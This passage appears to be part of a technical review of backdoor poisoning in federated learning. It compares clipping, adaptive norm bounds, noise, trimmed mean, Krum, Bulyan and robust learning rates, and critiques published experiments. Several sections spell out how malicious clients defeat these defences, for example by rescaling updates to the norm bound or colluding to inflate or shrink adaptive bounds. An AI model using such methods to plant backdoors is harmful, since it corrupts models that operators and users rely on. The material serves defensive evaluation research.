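Clipping completely stopped Dao and colleagues' single-round scaled attack on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 0.0%, and on handwritten characters it cut the ASR from 87.6% to 0.5%. It did far less against their unscaled 300-round attack:

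| Repeated attack | CIFAR-10, plain averaging | CIFAR-10, clipping | FEMNIST, plain averaging | FEMNIST, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Split trigger | 37.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rare real inputs as triggers | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| A3FL (optimised trigger) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| IBA (optimised trigger) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

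The figures are attack success rates in percent, averaged over the last 30 attack rounds. Only the split trigger on CIFAR-10 lost most of its effect. On FEMNIST, clipping made no useful difference to any of the five attacks. In training from scratch without attackers, clipping lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 74.8% to 73.3%.

A difference in server learning rate (η) could account for part of the nine-point gap between 58.2% and 48.9%. Dao and colleagues set η to 0.1 for defences with a server learning rate, but in the paper they don't give the norm bound or the η for plain averaging, and they refer readers to the code for detailed settings. If plain averaging used a higher η, that alone would have made its backdoor form faster.

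The published figures suggest that it did not. Under plain averaging, the ASR peaked at only 70.5% and the backdoor lasted 263 rounds, which resembles the slow but durable pattern that Dao and colleagues found at η = 0.1. Clipping gave a similar pattern, with a peak of 59.4% and a backdoor that lasted 127 rounds. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the ASR peaked above 90% and the backdoor faded within 20 rounds, as it does at a higher η. If plain averaging and clipping shared a low η while the other two rules used a higher one, that difference confounds the comparison between clipping and those two rules. This is only an inference, and a rerun that records η for every rule would settle it.

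The repeated attack was also weaker than it could have been, because its malicious clients did not scale their updates to use the full length that the bound allowed. The attackers in the single-round test did scale theirs, but had only one round. Neither test covers an attacker who repeatedly sends the longest permitted update.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that attacker in *Hammer and Anvil*. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and averaged the results over three runs. Against clipping, each malicious client rescales its update to a length of exactly C. One such client reached an ASR of 90.49%, with clean accuracy at 87.93%. Without a defence, one malicious client reached 99.62%, with clean accuracy at 83.02%. With eight malicious clients, the ASR under clipping rose to 99.97%. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a single adaptive client defeats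 any bound that leaves the model usable. In their notation, η is the norm bound, not the server learning rate.

The threat model gives the attacker full information about the defence and the benign updates, but this attack needs almost none of it. An attacker who doesn't know the norm bound C can send a very large update, and the server will scale it down to norm C. Knowing the bound matters only when the server discards updates that exceed it instead of scaling them down.

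The result is not directly comparable with the 48.9% from Dao and colleagues, because the two studies differ in the number of clients, the malicious share and the attack. It does show that testing clipping against unscaled attackers can greatly underestimate the risk. Evaluations of clipping should therefore include a repeated attack with updates as large as the norm bound allows.

Fenaux and colleagues recommend combining a defence that limits or rejects strong updates with one that removes weak backdoors afterwards. Their removal step fine-tunes the global model on a small clean dataset, such as 2,000 images. On its own, fine-tuning also failed against one adaptive client, which embedded the backdoor more strongly and reached an ASR of 87.47%. Three combinations were never defeated in their tests, but none of them used clipping as its only limit on updates. The approach requires clean data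 on the server, which Dao and colleagues rule out in their threat model.

### Why a bound does not transfer between tasks

Whether the norm bound C is tight or loose depends on how long benign updates are. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, reports benign lengths of about 1.2 on FEMNIST at round 10 and only 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. A bound of 1.2 suits FEMNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it would let a malicious update be four times as long as a benign one. If the bound were 0.3 instead, typical benign updates on FEMNIST would be cut to a quarter of their length.

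This difference comes from the training setups as well as the datasets. The FEMNIST clients held about 246 images each and trained for four epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, while the Fashion-MNIST clients held 30 images each and trained for two epochs at 0.1. The attack on FEMNIST also began after the model had converged, whereas the attack on Fashion-MNIST began with an untrained model. A norm bound copied from another paper is therefore unreliable unless the dataset, model and local training settings all match.

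Update lengths also change within a run, usually shrinking as the model converges. If benign lengths fall from 1.2 to 0.3 while the bound C stays at 1.2, the attacker can go from sending updates as long as a benign one to sending updates four times as long. The defence is then much weaker against a late attack than an early one. Qiao and colleagues found early lengths so unstable that they computed a new bound in every round instead of using a fixed one.

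The adaptive norm bound tested in FTA weakened earlier attacks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but not on FEMNIST. FTA attributes this failure to the larger benign updates on FEMNIST, which raise the bound. That cannot be the whole explanation, because larger benign updates also correct the backdoor more strongly. The result also depends on how much the model has to change to learn the backdoor. The FTA attack needs only a small change, because its triggers give an image internal features that already resemble those of the target class. It still reached an ASR above 98% on FEMNIST.

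Programs can also differ in what they count towards an update's length. Networks with batch normalisation store running averages of means and variances alongside their trained parameters. If the code counts these averages as part of the update, they can take up much of the permitted length. Two experiments with the same C then restrict the trained parameters differently if only one of them counts the averages.

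### Fixed and adaptive bounds

Suppose nine benign updates in a round have lengths 0.20, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.36, 0.40 and 0.60, and a malicious update has length 5. The table compares five ways of setting the bound. The last column gives the share of the benign updates' total length that remains after clipping, a rough guide to how much benign learning the server keeps.

| Rule | Bound | Malicious length after clipping | Benign length kept |
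|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 80th percentile | 0.40 | 0.40 | 93% |
| Average without the longest and shortest | 0.345 | 0.345 | 89% |
| Median | 0.31 | 0.31 | 85% |
| Median, with longer updates cut to the minimum | 0.31 | 0.20 | 70% |

A fixed bound is the only one of the five that malicious clients cannot influence. How much it reduces clean accuracy depends on the stage of training, because a bound low enough to be useful after convergence may severely slow learning in the early rounds.

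An operator can choose a fixed bound C by training without attackers at several bounds and keeping the lowest one that holds the loss of clean accuracy within a limit set in advance. This is easy in a simulation, where the experimenter knows which clients are honest. In a real deployment, though, malicious clients may join the tuning runs and send updates with large norms to make a high bound look normal. An evaluation that tunes C on clean runs of the same task therefore relies on information that an operator may not have.

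A bound set to the median length of each round's updates falls as the updates shrink. It shortens about half of them by design, and how much it removes depends on how much their lengths differ. In the example, the client with the longest benign update loses almost half of its contribution, while most others lose little. If that update is long because the client's data are unusual, the model learns less from those data.

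Malicious clients cannot move the median far while they are a minority in the round. In the example, one oversized update shifts it from 0.30 to 0.31. With ten updates, the median is the average of the fifth and sixth lengths, so five malicious clients can raise it as far as they like. If the server selects ten of 100 clients at random, it will pick at least five malicious ones in fewer than one round in a thousand when 10 of the 100 are malicious, and in about 14% of rounds when 30 are.

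The trimmed average that Qiao and colleagues used is more fragile. If the server drops the shortest and longest lengths, a single oversized update has little effect, but a second one enters the average. Replacing the benign length of 0.60 with another malicious length of 5 raises the bound from 0.345 to 0.895. Two updates of length 50 would raise it to 6.5. Qiao and colleagues never had more than one malicious client in a round, so they could not have observed this weakness.

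Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, apply the last rule in the table after a filter has removed suspicious updates. Their system, ABBR, keeps updates at full length if they are no longer than the median, and cuts longer ones to the shortest length in the round. They reason that a malicious update cut only to the median could still be longer than many benign ones. The rule also shortens the update of every benign client above the median. The client at 0.32 has its update cut to 0.20, while the client at 0.30 keeps its full length.

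An attacker can also exploit this rule, because any client can set the minimum. Suppose a second malicious client replaces the longest benign one and sends an update of nearly zero length, while the first shortens its own update to 0.28. The four longest benign updates then shrink to almost nothing, and the server keeps only 42% of the benign length. The malicious update's share of the total length rises from about 9% in the table to 22%. The attacker cannot see the other lengths in advance, but it can estimate them by training honestly on its own data. Using a low percentile instead of the minimum would make this attack harder.

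A running quantile changes the bound gradually from round to round. TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* advises starting at C = 1 and aiming for the 0.8 quantile, with an adjustment rate of 0.2. If p is the share of the round's updates no longer than C, the usual rule is

$$C \leftarrow C \cdot e^{-0.2\,(p - 0.8)}$$

When every update is shorter than the bound C, C falls by about 4% per round. If benign updates have lengths near 0.3, C takes about 23 rounds to fall from 1 to 0.4, and the bound is loose for any attack during this period. An experiment should start the attack after the bound settles, or test attacks both before and after.

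A high quantile reduces clean accuracy only slightly because it leaves most updates alone, but a smaller share of malicious clients is enough to control the bound. If one client in ten always sends an overlong update, the bound settles near the 0.89 quantile of the benign lengths instead of the 0.8 quantile. If three in ten do so, p can never exceed 0.7, so the bound grows by at least 2% per round and never settles. At that rate, it doubles about every 35 rounds and reaches about 400 times its original value after a 300-round attack. A ceiling on C would prevent this growth. The median tolerates a larger malicious share but hinders benign learning more.

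For ordinary training, TensorFlow reports that the exact quantile matters little if the learning rates are well tuned, although a very low quantile may require a higher server learning rate η. Under attack, raising η to compensate for a low bound also restores the influence that the attacker lost to clipping. One malicious client in ten can move the model by up to 0.03 per round with C = 0.3 and η = 1, and by the same amount with C = 0.15 and η = 2. If all benign updates have a norm of at least 0.3, the two settings also have the same effect on them. Experimenters who compare norm bounds should therefore report η alongside C, and state whether they retuned η for each bound.

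All of these rules require someone to measure the lengths honestly. Under secure aggregation the server cannot measure them, and a malicious client asked to clip its own update can refuse. One solution is for each client to provide a zero-knowledge proof that its update is short enough, which doesn't reveal the update. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem, but Fenaux and colleagues now consider them practical for clipping. In ABBR, each client instead splits its update between two servers that must not collude. The servers estimate lengths from a random projection, a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves distances. With ten clients per round, the projection reduces the millions of parameters in an image classifier to 1,599 numbers.

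### What noise adds

After clipping, the server can add random noise to every parameter. In the usual form it draws the noise from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is a multiple z of the norm bound:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{\eta}{K}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} \tilde{\Delta}_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\, z^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single participant from the finished model. In its simplest client-level form, differential privacy guarantees that replacing one client changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise.

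The same guarantee limits poisoning, because a malicious client counts as a replaced client. With m malicious clients, the expected ASR can be at most e^{mε} times its value without an attack. If the baseline is 6% and ε = 1 for the whole training run, one malicious client can raise the expected ASR to at most about 16%, and two can raise it to about 44%. With three, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee, although the attack may still fail in practice.

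Most noise defences against backdoors use far less noise than a useful privacy guarantee requires. A simplified calculation shows why small amounts offer limited protection against an attacker who takes part in many rounds. If one malicious client pushes the model in the same direction for T rounds, its total push grows in proportion to T. The noise in that direction is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder it, so its typical total grows only with √T. If the noise in that direction has a standard deviation z times the size of the push in each round, the total push is √T/z times the typical total noise, or about 17 times for z = 1 and 300 rounds. In a real network, noise may still damage a fragile backdoor while benign clients keep restoring accuracy on the main task. Only an experiment can show whether that happens before clean accuracy suffers.

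*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested clipping with added noise on the EMNIST digits. At C = 5, where clipping alone had failed, a small amount of noise helped suppress the backdoor and did little harm to overall performance. But lowering C to 3 had also suppressed it, with almost no loss of performance, so the experiment does not show that noise was necessary. Comparing a run with noise to a run with a tighter bound, at equal clean accuracy, would show which suppresses the backdoor better.

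The amount of noise in that experiment is unclear. The text gives a variance of 0.025 per coordinate (a standard deviation of 0.158), but a figure caption gives the standard deviation as 0.025. The paper also does not specify whether the server adds the noise to the sum of the 30 updates or to their average. Depending on the interpretation, z is 0.005, 0.03, 0.15 or 0.95. The highest value is about 190 times the lowest, so a replication could fail or succeed for this reason alone. Reports should give the standard deviation, the point at which the server adds the noise, and the resulting z.

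Clients can also add the noise themselves before sending their updates, which is called local differential privacy. This protects honest clients from a curious server, but malicious clients can leave the noise out. It also reduces accuracy more than adding noise at the server. If each of K clients adds as much noise as a trusted server would add once to the whole sum, the averaged update is √K times as noisy, or ten times for 100 clients.

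The ways of choosing a noise level have much the same weaknesses as the ways of choosing a bound:

| Rule | Cost in clean accuracy | Influence of malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard deviation | grows late in training, when benign updates shrink but the noise does not | none |
| Fixed multiple of C | follows the bound | raising C adds noise, and lowering C removes it |
| Set by a privacy target ε | often high, especially with few clients per round | the same, if C adapts |
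| Highest level that clean runs tolerate | limited in advance | only if they take part in the tuning runs |

When the noise scales with an adaptive bound, an attacker who manipulates the bound also changes the noise. If the bound follows a running quantile, an attacker with enough clients can raise it, which allows larger malicious updates and adds noise that reduces clean accuracy. If the bound follows the shortest update, a single client can bring both the bound and the noise close to zero. Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.strategy.dp_adaptive_clipping* combines an adaptive bound with Gaussian noise on the server, so an evaluation of such a system should record the bound and the noise level in every round.

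FLAME is a defence that filters updates by direction, clips the rest to the median length and adds noise. Its results depend heavily on the attack. Fenaux and colleagues needed two malicious clients out of 20 to break it, compared with one to break clipping alone. The ASR was 55.61% with two malicious clients and 98.25% with eight. Under Dao and colleagues' repeated pixel-pattern attack, the final ASR was 84.2% with FLAME, compared with 58.2% with plain averaging. FLAME's filter caught only about one in nine malicious updates and discarded many honest ones, and the clipping and noise did not make up for these errors.

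## Setting how many updates to trim or reject

Clipping keeps every update but limits its length. Other aggregation rules discard the updates, or parts of updates, that differ most from the rest. Most of these rules require the operator to set in advance how many malicious updates a round may contain. The server keeps malicious updates if this number is too low and discards honest ones if it is too high.

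### Trimmed mean and median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that treat each model parameter separately in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The trimmed mean sorts the K values that the clients sent for a parameter, drops the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the remaining K − 2b. The median is the middle value, or the average of the middle two if K is even. This is the same as the trimmed mean with the largest possible b. With ten clients, that is b = 4, which leaves only the middle two values to average.

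In this example, a positive change to one parameter helps the backdoor. Eight honest clients send changes of −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average zero. Two malicious clients each send 3.0 if they scale their updates, or 0.25 if they do not.

| Rule | Result with two values of 3.0 | Result with two values of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
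| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A setting of b = 1 is too low to remove both scaled updates, so one value of 3.0 remains. With b = 2 the server removes both, but the result is still 0.10 instead of zero because the server also drops the two lowest honest values.

Against the unscaled updates, trimming makes the result worse. A malicious value of 0.25 lies within the honest range, while −0.4 and −0.2 come from the honest clients whose data contradict the backdoor most strongly. The server drops those two values, so they no longer offset the backdoor. At b = 3, the result is twice the plain average even though the server has also removed both malicious values. Other honest values could give a different outcome, but the example shows that a trimmed mean can be worse than no defence.

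Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the trimmed mean requires the share of updates trimmed at each end, b/K, to be at least the share of clients that are malicious. Their error bound grows with b/K, so excessive trimming weakens the guarantee. The median has no trimming share to set, but its error bound has an extra term that matters when each client holds few examples.

In one experiment, two of 40 machines relabelled every handwritten digit y as 9 − y. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with plain averaging, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The experiment used b = 2, the true number of malicious machines, and divided the data evenly at random. Operators of federated systems rarely know how many machines are malicious, and their data is rarely divided this way.

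The trimmed mean and the median can differ between implementations. A trim ratio of 0.2 discards 40% of the values if it applies to each end, as in Yin and colleagues' definition, but 20% if it covers both ends together. When the number of updates is even, PyTorch's standard median function returns the lower of the two middle values instead of their average, which biases every parameter downwards.

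### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum compares whole updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, first considered choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding clients can defeat that rule. One sends a remote update that drags the average of all updates towards it, and the other sends exactly that average, which has the smallest total distance. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours:

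1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Krum needs K ≥ 2f + 3, so each score covers at least f + 1 neighbours. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) points out that colluders can lower each other's scores by sending identical updates, which are at zero distance from one another. But each of f colluders has only f − 1 accomplices, so its score includes at least two honest neighbours. If the malicious update is far from the honest ones, those two distances give it a high score.

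Krum gives identical updates a score of zero once there are at least K − f − 1 of them. With ten clients and f = 3, this requires six colluding clients. If the operator enters f = 7, which violates the condition, two are enough. Overestimating f can therefore make Krum easier to defeat, unless the program checks the condition. An operator might make this mistake by entering the number of malicious clients in the whole system instead of the number expected in a round.

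The guarantee also requires honest updates to agree closely. With ten clients, under Blanchard and colleagues' formula, their typical distance from the true gradient (the direction that reduces the loss fastest) must be less than 21% of the gradient's length at f = 1 and 11% at f = 3. Near convergence, the gradient shrinks but the differences between clients remain, so this condition eventually fails. Many backdoor evaluations, including BackFed, start their attacks at that stage.

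Multi-Krum averages the q best updates so that the server wastes less of the clients' work. In the 2017 version, the server runs Krum q times and removes the chosen update each time, which requires K − q ≥ 2f + 3. With ten clients and f = 1, q can be at most five. A simpler version computes the scores once and averages the K − f updates with the lowest scores, which is nine updates in this example. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this one-pass selection is robust.

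Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that the one-pass version is robust. They measure robustness by the largest possible squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the honest updates' mean squared distance from that average. For ten clients and q = K − f, their bounds put this ratio between 0.5 and 2.6 at f = 1, and between 3.0 and 7.8 at f = 3. Malicious clients can therefore move the result by at most √2.6 ≈ 1.6 times the typical honest deviation at f = 1, and √7.8 ≈ 2.8 times at f = 3.

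Like a norm bound, these limits apply to each round separately, so they do not rule out a backdoor that builds up over many rounds. They also widen as the clients' data differ more.

Bulyan, introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability*, addresses a weakness of distances in models with many parameters. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 10. A malicious client could put the whole difference of 10 into one parameter and look no more remote. Bulyan therefore adds a check on each parameter:

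1. The server runs Krum repeatedly and moves each chosen update to a shortlist, until the shortlist holds K − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the shortlist's median and averages the K − 4f values closest to it.

Bulyan needs K ≥ 4f + 3, so with ten clients f can be at most 1, which leaves eight updates on the shortlist and six values in each average. *The Hidden Vulnerability* also tested a high f without any attackers, using 39 workers and f = 9. Learning slowed down, as expected when each average contains only three values.

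Published versions of Krum and Bulyan differ slightly. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a form of Krum that leaves out the f furthest updates instead of f + 1. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes a Bulyan that shortlists K − 2f − 2 updates and averages K − 4f − 2 values. With ten clients and f = 1, it shortlists six updates instead of eight and averages four values instead of six. A report should therefore give these counts as well as f.

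### How many malicious clients a round contains

Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten at random. The probability that a round contains exactly m malicious clients is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{10}{m}\binom{90}{10-m}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

| Malicious clients in the round | Probability | Expected rounds out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.330 | 99.1 |
| 1 | 0.408 | 122.4 |
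| 2 | 0.202 | 60.5 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 15.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.008 | 2.5 |

The average is one malicious client per round, but two or more appear with probability 0.26, or in about 78 of 300 rounds, and three or more with probability 0.06, or in about 18 rounds. Setting f = 1 or b = 1 to match the average is therefore too low in about a quarter of the rounds. Bulyan is limited to f = 1 here. If the server selected 15 clients instead, Bulyan could use f = 3, and the number of malicious clients would exceed f in only about 4% of rounds.

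Setting f to the average number of malicious clients per round is no safer when rounds are larger. In BackFed's FEMNIST setup, each round has 30 clients, of which three are malicious on average, but about 35% of rounds have four or more. These figures assume that clients are selected at random, and would differ under a fixed schedule of attackers.

Trimming with a higher b fails less often, but each failure does more damage. With ten clients and b = 3, the server averages only four values, so a fourth malicious value that escapes trimming has a weight of one quarter instead of one tenth. If the attackers scale their updates, one such round may be enough to plant the backdoor. A run of 300 rounds has a 92% chance of including a round with four or more malicious clients. About one random seed in twelve will therefore produce no such round, and the defence will look better by chance.

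### When honest clients look like attackers

Suppose only one of ten clients has examples of a certain class. It sends +1.0 for a parameter that helps recognise the class, and the other nine send zero. The plain average is 0.1, but the median and any trimmed mean with b ≥ 1 give zero. Krum also gives zero, because it picks one of the nine identical updates. A client planting a backdoor could send the same values as the honest client, so no rule based only on the values can keep the honest client's contribution and reject the attacker's.

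Dao and colleagues trained models from scratch on FEMNIST without attackers to measure how much robust aggregation lowers accuracy. Clean accuracy was 74.8% with plain averaging, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median. The gap between the trimmed mean and the median suggests that accuracy falls steeply as b approaches half of K. Krum did better than the median even though it used only one update in 30, possibly because it applies a complete update whose parameters fit together, while the median combines values from different clients. Clients with unusual data probably lose the most accuracy, which the overall figures don't show.

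Differences between honest clients can also help an attacker. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST against an untargeted attack. When they lowered the Dirichlet parameter α from 0.5 to 0.1, which made the clients' data more uneven, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59%. Without an attack, it fell only from 88% to 86%. They explain that the honest updates were more spread out, which made malicious updates harder to tell apart from them.

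### Why the ranking of the rules reverses

Krum defended better than the trimmed mean against Dao and colleagues' repeated fixed-pattern attack on CIFAR-10, but worse against their single-round attack. The table also shows results for the other rules. All figures except lifespans are attack success rates in percent.

| Rule | Repeated attack, last 30 rounds | Repeated attack, peak | Lifespan (rounds) | Single-round scaled attack |
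|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 | 99.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 | 49.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 | 75.8 |
| RLR (explained below) | 11.3 | 100.0 | 97 | 0.0 |

The trimmed mean stops the single-round attack because scaling makes the malicious values extreme for most parameters, so the server drops them. In the repeated attack, malicious clients do not scale their updates. Dao and colleagues argue that these updates, which come from training with a low share of poisoned examples, differ too little from honest ones for trimming or the median to remove.

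That explains why trimming fails, but not why the ASR is 24 points higher than with plain averaging. The cause may be the loss of honest corrections, as in the ten-number example, or the possible difference in server learning rate that also complicates the comparison with clipping. Running the trimmed mean code with b = 0 would distinguish between these causes, because it should reproduce the plain averaging result exactly unless some other setting differs.

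Krum performs well in the repeated attack because it applies only one update per round. That update is usually honest, and when it is malicious, later honest updates can repair the damage. Dao and colleagues conclude that Krum is reliable against repeated attacks, but their other results contradict this. With rare real inputs as triggers on FEMNIST, the ASR was 96.5% under Krum and 91.6% under plain averaging. With the optimised trigger IBA, the ASR under Krum reached 100% on both datasets.

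They explain Krum's failure in the single-round attack by saying that the scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other. If f satisfied K ≥ 2f + 3, this explanation would require about half of the ten updates to be malicious. For example, with three malicious updates and f = 3, each malicious update's score would include three large distances to honest updates, while the honest updates' scores would include none. But if half of the updates had been malicious, the trimmed mean could not have removed them all, and its ASR of 0.8% would be very surprising.

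If f was set too high, Krum could have selected one of two or three nearly identical malicious updates, while a trimmed mean with b = 3 would still have removed them. This could explain both results, but it is a conjecture because the paper leaves b, f and the number of attackers in that round to its code. Krum does not always fail against this attack. On handwritten characters, with 30 clients per round, it reduced the ASR from 87.6% to 0.6%. A rerun should record f, the number of malicious clients and which client Krum selected.

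The median's 49.8% is also puzzling. The median trims as much as possible, so too little trimming cannot explain why it did so much worse than the trimmed mean. Differences between seeds or in how the code computes the median are more plausible causes.

### What knowing the true number is worth

Dao and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum as a detector of malicious updates. In every round, they gave the server the true number of malicious clients, and Multi-Krum rejected that many updates. On CIFAR-10 with the fixed pattern, it caught 83% of the malicious updates and reduced the ASR to 12.2%. They call it the best detector in the comparison.

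No real operator has this information. To estimate its value, suppose the server could rank every malicious update as worse than every honest one. In the set-up above, 300 rounds contain on average 300 malicious and 2,700 honest updates.

| Assumed f | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True number in each round | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in every round | 99 | 99 |
| 2 in every round | 21 | 321 |
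| 3 in every round | 3 | 603 |

With a fixed f, even a perfect ranking would let through a third of the malicious updates or reject many honest ones. Setting f to the true number of malicious updates in each round removes this trade-off. In rounds without attackers, the server then rejects nothing, so the reported false positive rate of 0.0% is guaranteed and does not show that Multi-Krum is accurate. Without attackers, this version is also the same as plain averaging, so its clean accuracy does not show how much a fixed f would lower accuracy.

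Knowing the number of malicious updates helps much less when the defence ranks updates poorly. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum was given the correct number but caught only 26.3% of the malicious updates with the fixed pattern. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 13%. Multi-Krum caught 2.1% with rare real inputs and 0.2% with IBA. Rates so far below chance mean that the malicious updates were closer to their neighbours than most honest updates were, so raising f in these cases would mainly discard more honest clients.

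A fair comparison would run Multi-Krum with several fixed values of f and also with f set to the true number of malicious updates. The difference in results would measure how much knowing the true number helps, and the best fixed value would show what an operator could achieve without knowing it.

### The robust learning rate

The robust learning rate (RLR) uses the clients' agreement on the direction of each change. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, designed it specifically against backdoors. For each parameter j, every client's update counts as a vote of +1 or −1 according to its sign. The server compares the size of the total with a threshold s:

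$$\eta_j = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{K} \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j})\right| \ge s \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The server then multiplies the average update for that parameter by ηⱼ. When too few clients agree, it moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average. The idea is that malicious clients alone cannot reach the threshold, so the reversal pushes the model away from the backdoor.

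Ozdayi and colleagues' verbal description omits the absolute value in the formula. Code written from that description would reverse the update to every parameter that the clients agree to decrease.

With ten clients, a vote of eight to two gives a total of 6, and seven to three gives 4, so a threshold of 4 requires at least seven clients to agree. The total is always even when no client sends zero, so thresholds of 3 and 4 are the same rule, and a sweep that tests both wastes a run. Thresholds also do not transfer between different numbers of clients. With 30 clients, a threshold of 4 requires only 17 to agree, or 57% instead of 70%.

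The threshold must be higher than the number of malicious clients but low enough for honest clients to reach it. If each of ten honest clients independently has a 70% chance of a positive sign, the vote reaches 4 only about two thirds of the time. The server therefore reverses about a third of such parameters even with no attacker. This can do more harm than trimming, which would only ignore some of the values.

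Dao and colleagues got a clean accuracy of only 27.9% on FEMNIST when they trained with RLR from scratch, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. A likely cause is that clients' updates disagree in sign, since each FEMNIST client is a different writer. Ozdayi and colleagues, however, report minimal loss of accuracy with RLR, including on uneven data. A different threshold could explain much of the gap between these results, and testing several thresholds on the same task would show whether it does.

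RLR's low accuracy makes its apparent successes harder to interpret, because a model that classifies poorly may also fail to learn a backdoor. On FEMNIST, RLR held the ASR at 0.3% or less against four of five repeated attacks, the best result of any rule in that comparison. Interpreting this result requires the clean accuracy from the same runs, which may have been higher than 27.9% because they started from a well-trained model.

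On CIFAR-10, the late average ASR makes RLR look more effective than it was. Against the fixed pattern, the average was 11.3%, but the ASR peaked at 100% and the lifespan was 97 rounds. With rare real inputs as triggers, the average was 2.8%, the peak 100% and the lifespan 133 rounds. Both results are possible only if the ASR fluctuated widely or rose after the attack ended, and an average over 30 rounds does not show either.

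A peak ASR of 100% can also mean that reversals have damaged the model so badly that it assigns every image to the target class. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then 10%, so plotting both measures for every round would distinguish a working backdoor from a broken model.

### FedSGD and FedAvg

The training algorithm can also change how well a trim count appears to work. In FedSGD, each client sends a single gradient computed on a sample of its data, instead of training for whole epochs as in FedAvg. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed used FedSGD. They also tested the trimmed mean under both algorithms, with 20% malicious clients and b set to the true number of malicious clients. The trimmed mean looked weaker under FedSGD on all four image datasets.

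For MNIST, they cite an earlier study in which an attack on FedSGD reduced accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds. With FedAvg, they reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced this only to 96%. They attribute the difference to faster training, which gives the attacker fewer rounds to do damage. However, they tuned FedAvg for accuracy and copied the FedSGD settings from earlier papers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, accuracy still fell by as much as 50% when they used FedAvg with the trimmed mean.

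These results concern untargeted attacks, and backdoors could become either easier or harder to plant. Fewer rounds leave less time to plant a backdoor, but longer local training lets a malicious client learn it more thoroughly before each submission. Longer local training also lets honest clients with different data drift further apart, which makes it easier for malicious values to escape trimming. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues proved their guarantees for clients that send gradients, as in FedSGD, so the proofs do not settle the question for FedAvg. An experiment would have to compare the two algorithms at equal clean accuracy and report the number of poisoned rounds for each.

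## The benign clients' learning rate, epochs and batch size

Aggregation rules limit what malicious clients can add to the model. How quickly the model loses a backdoor depends mostly on the benign clients, whose updates push it back towards correct answers. The strength of that push depends on their learning rate (the size of each training step, separate from the server learning rate η), number of epochs and batch size. Lachnit and Karame studied these settings and found that many published attacks look stronger than they should because the benign settings were poorly chosen.

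### A learning rate that drops when the attack starts

*A3FL* (2023) presents an attack that optimises its trigger during training. Earlier attacks of this kind fitted the trigger to the attacker's local model, so the trigger worked much less well on the global model. A3FL optimises the trigger for predicted changes in the global model, partly so that the backdoor survives after the attacker leaves.

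In the published settings, the benign learning rate declines steadily from 0.02 after round 1,500, then drops to 0.002 as soon as the attack starts. For an attack starting in round 2,000, this would be a cut from 0.013 to 0.002. When Lachnit and Karame kept the benign rate constant instead, the ASR after the attack fell by about 42% and the backdoor's lifespan by up to 79%. Clean accuracy also fell, by up to 9.7%, so the operator would have a legitimate reason to lower the rate at some point, but the published settings are a problem because they lower it just as the attack starts.

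Cutting the learning rate to 0.002 probably helps A3FL's malicious clients by making the global model change more slowly. A trigger fitted to the current model keeps working if the model barely changes, and benign clients need more rounds to overwrite the backdoor. The cut does not make the malicious updates larger than the benign ones, because the malicious clients also train at 0.002.

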